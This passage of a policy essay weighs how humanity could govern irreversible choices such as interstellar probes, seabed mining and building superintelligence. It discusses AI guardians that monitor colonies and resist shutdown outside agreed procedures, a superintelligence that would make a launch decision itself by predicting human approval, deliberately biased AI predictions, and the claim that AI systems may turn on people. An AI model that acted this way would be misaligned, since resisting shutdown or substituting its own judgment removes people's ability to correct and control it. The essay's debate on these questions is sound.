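Prediction also introduces errors that people would struggle to detect. Suppose 63 per cent of people would support a launch, and an AI predicts all of them correctly but mistakes one opponent in ten for a supporter. Predicted support would be 66.7 per cent, just enough for a two-thirds majority. Whoever trained the system might have introduced that bias deliberately. If a superintelligence launched the probe because it had predicted humanity's approval, it would have made the decision itself.

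AI could help in less risky ways. Konya and colleagues suggest that it could tailor the discussion to each participant and check that people understand the question. It could also translate between members of an assembly who share no language. People would still cast the votes and could say afterwards whether the AI had represented them fairly.

### The moratorium that failed

At their October 2025 meeting in Abu Dhabi, IUCN's members voted on a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems. Engineered organisms that survive and breed may be impossible to recall, as opponents of the technology argued. Grist quotes Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth as saying, "It's irreversible."

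The members approved five amendments and then, on 15 October, rejected the amended motion (IUCN, *8th Sitting vote results*, 2025). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) describes the defeat as narrow, and GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, puts the margin at one vote. A day earlier, the members had adopted the policy on synthetic biology, which allows case-by-case decisions. Revive & Restore, which promotes biotechnology in conservation, reports in *Innovation Wins* (2025) that the policy won 88 per cent of the vote.

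Supporters of waiting had to win this vote, but when an act is irreversible, the people who want to go ahead should have to win. The members voted on whether to endorse a moratorium, so an even split left any government free to allow such releases. If they had voted on whether to endorse releases, and required a two-thirds majority, an even split would have meant waiting. The choice of question probably mattered more here than the choice between a simple majority and two thirds would have.

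The vote had limited consequences because IUCN's resolutions do not bind governments. It was also not a vote of humanity, since the organisation's more than 1,500 members include 92 states and over 1,200 non-governmental organisations. Most releases of engineered wildlife would be a matter for the countries affected, as would a gene drive against malaria mosquitoes.

### The deep seabed

The best working precedent for a decision by humanity is the system for governing deep-seabed mining. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a 1982 treaty with about 170 parties, gives mankind as a whole the rights to minerals in the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The International Seabed Authority decides who may mine there.

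Seabed mining is at least partly irreversible, because the lumps it removes, called polymetallic nodules, grow only a few millimetres in a million years, and some animals live on them. Mining one area would not change the conditions of life everywhere, so opening a single mine is probably not a species-wide decision. But the International Seabed Authority shows what an institution for such decisions might look like.

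All the treaty's parties sit in the Authority's assembly, and 36 of them sit on its council. If the council cannot reach consensus, it can settle most questions of substance by a two-thirds vote. The council also has chambers for countries with different interests, such as large consumers of the metals, major investors in mining and developing countries, and a majority in any one chamber can block a decision. This is a compromise between one vote per country and votes in proportion to stakes, and a body that decided on launches could copy it.

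A council that decides on probe launches should not copy the International Seabed Authority's rule for approving mines. Under a 1994 agreement that industrialised countries had sought, the Authority's council must approve a mining plan that its technical commission recommends unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. If 23 of the 36 members voted against a plan and 13 voted for it, the plan would pass. The supermajority requirement therefore protects the applicant, even though mining is the irreversible choice. Investors understandably favour this rule because they spend heavily before they apply. Applied to a probe, it would allow a launch that nearly two thirds of the council opposed.

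The United States never joined the treaty. A 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license American companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025, while the Authority was still negotiating its rules for commercial mining, President Trump ordered officials to speed up this licensing. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) criticises the policy as a way for companies to bypass United Nations protections.

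NOAA has since certified the company's exploration application, its first certification under the 1980 law since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), published by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the two groups. They say the agency failed to publish documents the law requires it to release, including studies of the environmental effects. Other companies are also applying. Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reports that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. cleared an early stage of the process in June.

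The Metals Company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December 2026 on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If the agency grants the permit, one government will have licensed a company, without a vote by any of the Authority's members, to take minerals that about 170 parties have agreed belong to everyone.

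## Enforcement, and the risk of a permanent ruler

If one government licenses a seabed mine that the rest of the world opposes, most of the damage stays on one stretch of seabed, but a single company or government could decide for everyone by launching a self-replicating probe. A ban on launches therefore works only if someone can stop every company and government that might attempt one, including the most powerful.

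Promises would not be enough for long. If 50 countries could launch a probe, and each had a one in a thousand chance of breaking the agreement in any given year, the agreement would probably fail within 14 years. To keep the chance of failure over a century to 1 per cent, each country's annual chance would have to be one in 500,000. Supporters of a lasting bar therefore need a body that can stop a launch by force. But a body that could overpower any government might be impossible to remove, so setting it up could itself be irreversible.

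### Hanson's objection

*'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that supporters of the long reflection misunderstand where irreversible change comes from. Most of it comes from many small, local choices rather than a single dramatic act. These choices are correlated because people share expectations and desires, and within a few decades they can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive, even if it were possible in principle. For example, nobody decided that American cities should depend on cars, but undoing that dependence now would mean rebuilding much of those cities.

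Governments would have to control ordinary life almost everywhere to prevent all practically irreversible change for centuries, whereas they have to watch for only a few exceptional events to prevent a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a pandemic. Hanson thinks preventing all such change would need coordination so much stronger and more intrusive that it could fairly be called world government.

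He also doubts that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a world where little changed except philosophical debate would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change, and the regime might last forever. For example, if nine tenths of humanity had to agree, slightly more than a tenth could prevent it.

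This is a strong objection to halting all irreversible change for ten thousand years, but a weaker one to a short list of reserved matters. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think longer about especially important actions. How much control that takes depends on the action. Watching for fast interstellar launches resembles watching for nuclear war, because a launch needs a great deal of energy and equipment in one place. Heritable editing is closer to the small choices he describes, since millions of parents might each make one. Digital minds could be easy to police while they need large data centres, but much harder if the chips to run them get cheap.

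Hanson could reply that a short list would not protect much. Culture will keep drifting while the probes wait, and the people who eventually vote may hold values that nobody today would endorse. That is probably true, but the stars will still be there and those people will still be able to make the decision, which an earlier launch would take away from them.

He has since dropped one part of his worry. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson observes that policies now converge around the world without a world government, because the elites who set them share a culture. He thinks cultures improve by competing, so he expects a single world culture to decay until others replace it. If he is right, a worldwide norm against launching probes could form fairly easily today and then disappear along with the culture that held it.

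### The lock-in paradox

An enforcer that people can easily dismantle would not protect much. If a launch needs two thirds of the world's votes but a simple majority can abolish the body that enforces this rule, a company with 55 per cent support would campaign to abolish the body and then launch. The enforcer therefore has to be at least as hard to remove as the ban is to lift. It also has to last as long as the ban does, so keeping humanity's options open for a thousand years seems to require locking in one institution for that whole period.

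Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives three conditions for an event to shape the very long run: history could easily have gone another way, the effects last for much of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. Both a successful enforcer and a tyrant would probably meet all three.

The calculation of option value can include the risk of tyranny. In the earlier example, launching now is worth 20 on average and waiting for the answer is worth 60. Let q be the chance that the enforcer becomes a permanent tyrant during the wait, and suppose this is as bad as a failed launch, at −100. Waiting is then worth 60(1 − q) − 100q, which is more than 20 only if q is below 25 per cent. If tyranny were ten times as bad as a failed launch, q would have to be below about 4 per cent.

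The risk also builds up. At one in a thousand a year, it reaches 25 per cent after about 290 years. A ten-thousand-year reflection requires an enforcer far more trustworthy than any government in history.

But doing without an enforcer might also produce a permanent ruler. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority by seizing unclaimed resources in the Solar System, which could increase its energy supply a billionfold. The risk of tyranny with an enforcer therefore has to be compared with the risk without one, and an enforcer might reduce it.

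Making one rule permanent can also keep other choices open. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which takes one option away from voters and protects most of the rest. An enforcer that could only stop launches would be similar, but it would be hard to keep anything so powerful to such a narrow task.

### A guardian on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes an enforcer of this kind in more detail than any other proposal. It develops a suggestion from the space supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence. The suggestion is that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry a superintelligence, which would stop the colony from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government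 whose only role is to protect people from force, theft and broken contracts.

The guardian has to travel with the probe because no distant government could act in time. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might then prefer to strengthen their own defences. Even if defence were so easy that conquest was impossible, Forethought thinks a single rogue star system could still do three kinds of harm. It could join a race for resources and waste much of what it found on going faster. It could set off a disaster such as vacuum decay, which would spread beyond one galaxy and might destroy every other colony it reached. Or it could create suffering on a vast scale, with nobody close enough to stop it.

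To prevent this, the guardian would keep overwhelming superiority in its own colony. It would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligence there, audit how people used their computers, and require every departing probe to carry a copy of the guardian. In other matters, the inhabitants could govern themselves as they liked.

The guardian could also enforce contracts between parties at different stars if both asked it to. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to spend some resources on what the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for some two million years, and he will keep his side of the deal until then. A guardian in Andromeda could hold Andy to the deal from the start.

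Legitimate authorities could update every guardian's rules, either to add a prohibition that everyone had voted for or to cover a newly discovered way to destroy the universe, but distance would make this much less useful. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even if officials counted the votes at its centre, ballots from the edge would take some 50,000 years to arrive and the result would take as long to get back. Another colony might discover the same method of destruction before the warning reached it. The rules would therefore have to be nearly right before the first probe left, and Forethought suggests delaying launches so that people can reflect on them.

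Forethought proposes that the guardians switch themselves off after people have settled every reachable star, and ideally after the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of contact, so that a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. Most of the people who will ever live might live after that point, free of surveillance. But it is roughly 100 billion years away, and the Milky Way and Andromeda would never lose contact because gravity binds them together. The guardians would therefore be permanent for anyone who could vote on creating them.

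Forethought calls the proposal a lock-in event. It warns that rules too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, while people would evade or rewrite rules too narrow or too easy to change. It adds that surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, and would probably oppose the proposal if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only their narrow code.

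If all the guardians had the same design, a flaw in it could affect every colony at once. Using several designs would reduce that risk, but would make it more likely that at least one is flawed. For example, if each of ten independent designs has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there is almost no chance that all ten fail, but a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one does. A single design is safer if the worry is vacuum decay, where one unguarded colony could destroy everyone, but ten are safer if the worry is guardians that turn on the people they guard, because most colonies would escape.

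The largest gap in the proposal is that a guardian cannot stop a company on Earth from launching an unguarded probe. If that probe left at close to the speed of light, guarded probes sent later would never catch it, and its copies would carry no guardian either. Guardians are therefore useful only if somebody can already prevent every unauthorised launch.

### Licences, inspectors, expiry dates and norms

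Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses three things that might let people choose their future instead of leaving it to competition: world government, strong global coordination and defensive advantage. Defensive advantage would not prevent a launch, and it would protect whoever reached a star first, so coordination is the only one of the three left for anyone who wants to avoid a world government.

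Licensing is the easiest kind of enforcement. Most companies want to stay in business, so they will obey a law that forbids launches without a licence. But a licence does not restrain the government that grants it, and a company that one country turns down can apply to another. Licensing works only if every government able to host a launch applies the same rule, and the governments need some way to check on one another.

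*AI 2040* sets out a detailed plan for this kind of checking on AI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it in their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it. The United States and China would agree to prevent runaway improvement in AI. Each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else verified what those companies were doing, with no single global regulator. About 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would be too slow to keep up.

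Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume much faster than before. Kokotajlo therefore wants the parties to be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal began, which would return them roughly to where they started.

Inspection would suit fast probes for a similar reason, since the equipment to launch them is large. It could not physically stop a nuclear power that had decided to launch, but it would give other governments time to threaten, bargain or prepare, without putting anyone in charge of the world. If inspection failed, the result would be an unauthorised launch, which would be terrible but would not give the inspectors tyrannical power.

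An expiry date would address Hanson's fear that a ban might never end, but if people cannot agree on whether to renew the ban, the launch becomes legal. One solution is to hold a vote every 30 years and let just one third of the voters renew the ban. This is mathematically almost the same as requiring two thirds to approve a launch, except that the vote has to take place, so officials cannot keep the ban going by never holding one. The inspectors' powers could expire on the same date, which would give them a reason not to abuse them.

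Norms among rivals don't need an institution. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause in AI if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. Such promises commit the companies to nothing until somebody can verify that the others have slowed. Inspectors would make the promises much more meaningful, because they could check the condition each company has already named.

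These weaker means might well work for a few decades. But if each of 50 countries has a small chance of defecting each year, at least one probably will over centuries, so anyone who wants a very long wait will be tempted to set up a guardian on Earth.

### Building the guardian is itself a reserved matter

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposes such a guardian, a superintelligence whose only job is to keep world peace. The United States and China might build it together under a treaty. It would prevent invasions, large bioterror attacks and the creation of rival superintelligences that it could not trust. It would keep improving itself so that other AI systems could safely become more capable too.

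It would also block premature claims to space. Neyman imagines a 1700 treaty in which England gives its parts of Canada to the other great powers in exchange for the whole Milky Way except Earth. He thinks the treaty would be illegitimate today, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving up. Similarly, if Singapore bought a large part of the universe now and sent probes to settle it, the guardian should stop the probes.

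Neyman hopes this would lock in almost nothing, since the guardian's role is limited and the major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. But a consensus rule gives each major power a veto, so any power that benefited from the guardian could keep it forever. A reader raised another difficulty in a comment. The terms people accept in a negotiation depend on what happens if it fails, and today the last resort between countries is war. If the guardian forbids war, its designers have to decide who gets unclaimed space when nobody can agree, and that decision might determine most later ones.

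Another version would have a Chinese guardian oversee the United States and its allies and an American one oversee everyone else. That divides the power, but Neyman leaves open who would prevail if the two disagreed about, say, an invasion of Taiwan.

Creating a guardian of this kind is itself an irreversible, species-wide decision, because the guardian would resist any attempt to shut it down outside the agreed procedure and would change the conditions of life for everyone on Earth. If only a superintelligence can enforce the list of reserved matters, and building a superintelligence is on the list, then humanity would need a superintelligence to stop people from building one. People can avoid this circularity only by enforcing that item themselves, by ordinary means, until humanity has decided together whether to build one. This may be possible for now because computing power is concentrated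 in large data centres.

Several proposals already treat superintelligence in roughly this way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is a claim about who has the authority to decide, because even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence was safe, the ban would stand until the public wanted it lifted. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says the statement simply asks for adequate safety measures, but that describes only the first condition.

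The statement does not specify which public has to agree or how large a majority is needed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that AI developers had not been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had, but its poll covered only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population.

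The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, September 2026) is stricter. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place, with penalties including up to 20 years in prison. Sen. Bernie Sanders says in his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that Americans and "people throughout the world must determine that future", but his bill gives people in other countries no way to do so. It would require the United States to seek a worldwide ban, but Congress and an American agency would decide what happened in the United States. A future Congress could repeal the ban.

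The bill's threshold is also a problem. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A reserved matter needs a threshold that nobody has crossed. Otherwise the law has to take away something people already have, which is much harder than stopping them from building it.

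The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably want what people intend. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of anything like this at 5 to 20 per cent. The agreement would start with two governments that represent about a fifth of humanity, and would eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or helps make the chips. Most countries do neither, so they might have no say in when the pause ended. The plan is a good example of combining delay with a ban on acting alone, but it would not give the decision to humanity as a whole.

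In *Claude's Constitution*, written for Anthropic's AI model, Askell and Carlsmith treat giving AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much bigger step than letting them act more independently, and want to avoid such decisions for now where possible. They ask Claude to put human oversight above its other priorities because training might have given it harmful values that nobody has noticed. They also think a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic goes ahead anyway, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front. Anthropic is reasoning as a competitor in a race, and only an agreement that also bound its rivals would remove this reason for going ahead.

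Under the constitution, Claude must also refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the models Anthropic supplies to the American military need not follow the constitution. An AI system that enforced reserved matters would be more like a military system than a chatbot, so the rule might not apply where people most needed it.

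### What a pause would cost

Pausing AI to avoid a permanent ruler could itself concentrate power. An agency that can inspect every data centre and order the destruction of AI systems would have great influence over the economy. Companies that were ahead when the pause began might face fewer new rivals. The governments running the inspections could use them to spy on competitors or on their own citizens.

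*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for keeping ordinary liberal institutions through the changes that AI brings, and compares people who want a radical transition to Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation and concluded that capitalism had to give way to a new kind of society. But countries with property rights, free contracts and democratic government avoided the worst outcomes. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and political power is more widely spread.

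The comparison is a good reason to prefer inspectors and courts to a guardian. It is less reassuring about irreversible acts, because liberal societies improved largely by correcting their mistakes. Workers in Marx's time also had bargaining power because employers and armies needed them. *How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once human labour no longer matters to the economy or the military.

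Kokotajlo thinks a race would concentrate power more than a pause would. The winner might be a few chief executives or one president, with sole control of an army of superintelligent systems. In Axios' *First look* (2026), he says AI companies should be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Rivals could then catch up during the slowdown, so whether a pause entrenches the leaders depends a good deal on whether they have to publish their research. Publishing would also help anyone who meant to cheat on the pause, which makes inspection more important.

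A pause could also lead to a great many deaths. At the present rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, some 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or around 7.5 per cent of people now alive. This is an upper bound on the deaths the delay would cause, since it assumes that superintelligence would have saved all of these people from its first day. If all deaths count equally and future generations do not count, the delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points.

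In his interview, Kokotajlo says that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. Rodriguez and Cox report that he puts the chance of total catastrophe under *AI 2040* at roughly 15 per cent. If he is approximately right, the delay easily passes this test. Someone who puts the present danger at 5 per cent would reject the delay, because no plan can reduce a 5 per cent risk by 7.5 points. The delay would look better to both if AI short of superintelligence could do much of the medical research in the meantime. *AI 2040* forecasts systems better than top human experts by the mid-2030s, and if those prevented half the deaths, the required reduction would fall to under 4 points.

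A pause with no end date is harder to justify in this way. At the present rate, about three billion people would die over 50 years, so a pause of that length would have to reduce the risk by nearly 40 percentage points. Its supporters would have to count people not yet born to defend it.
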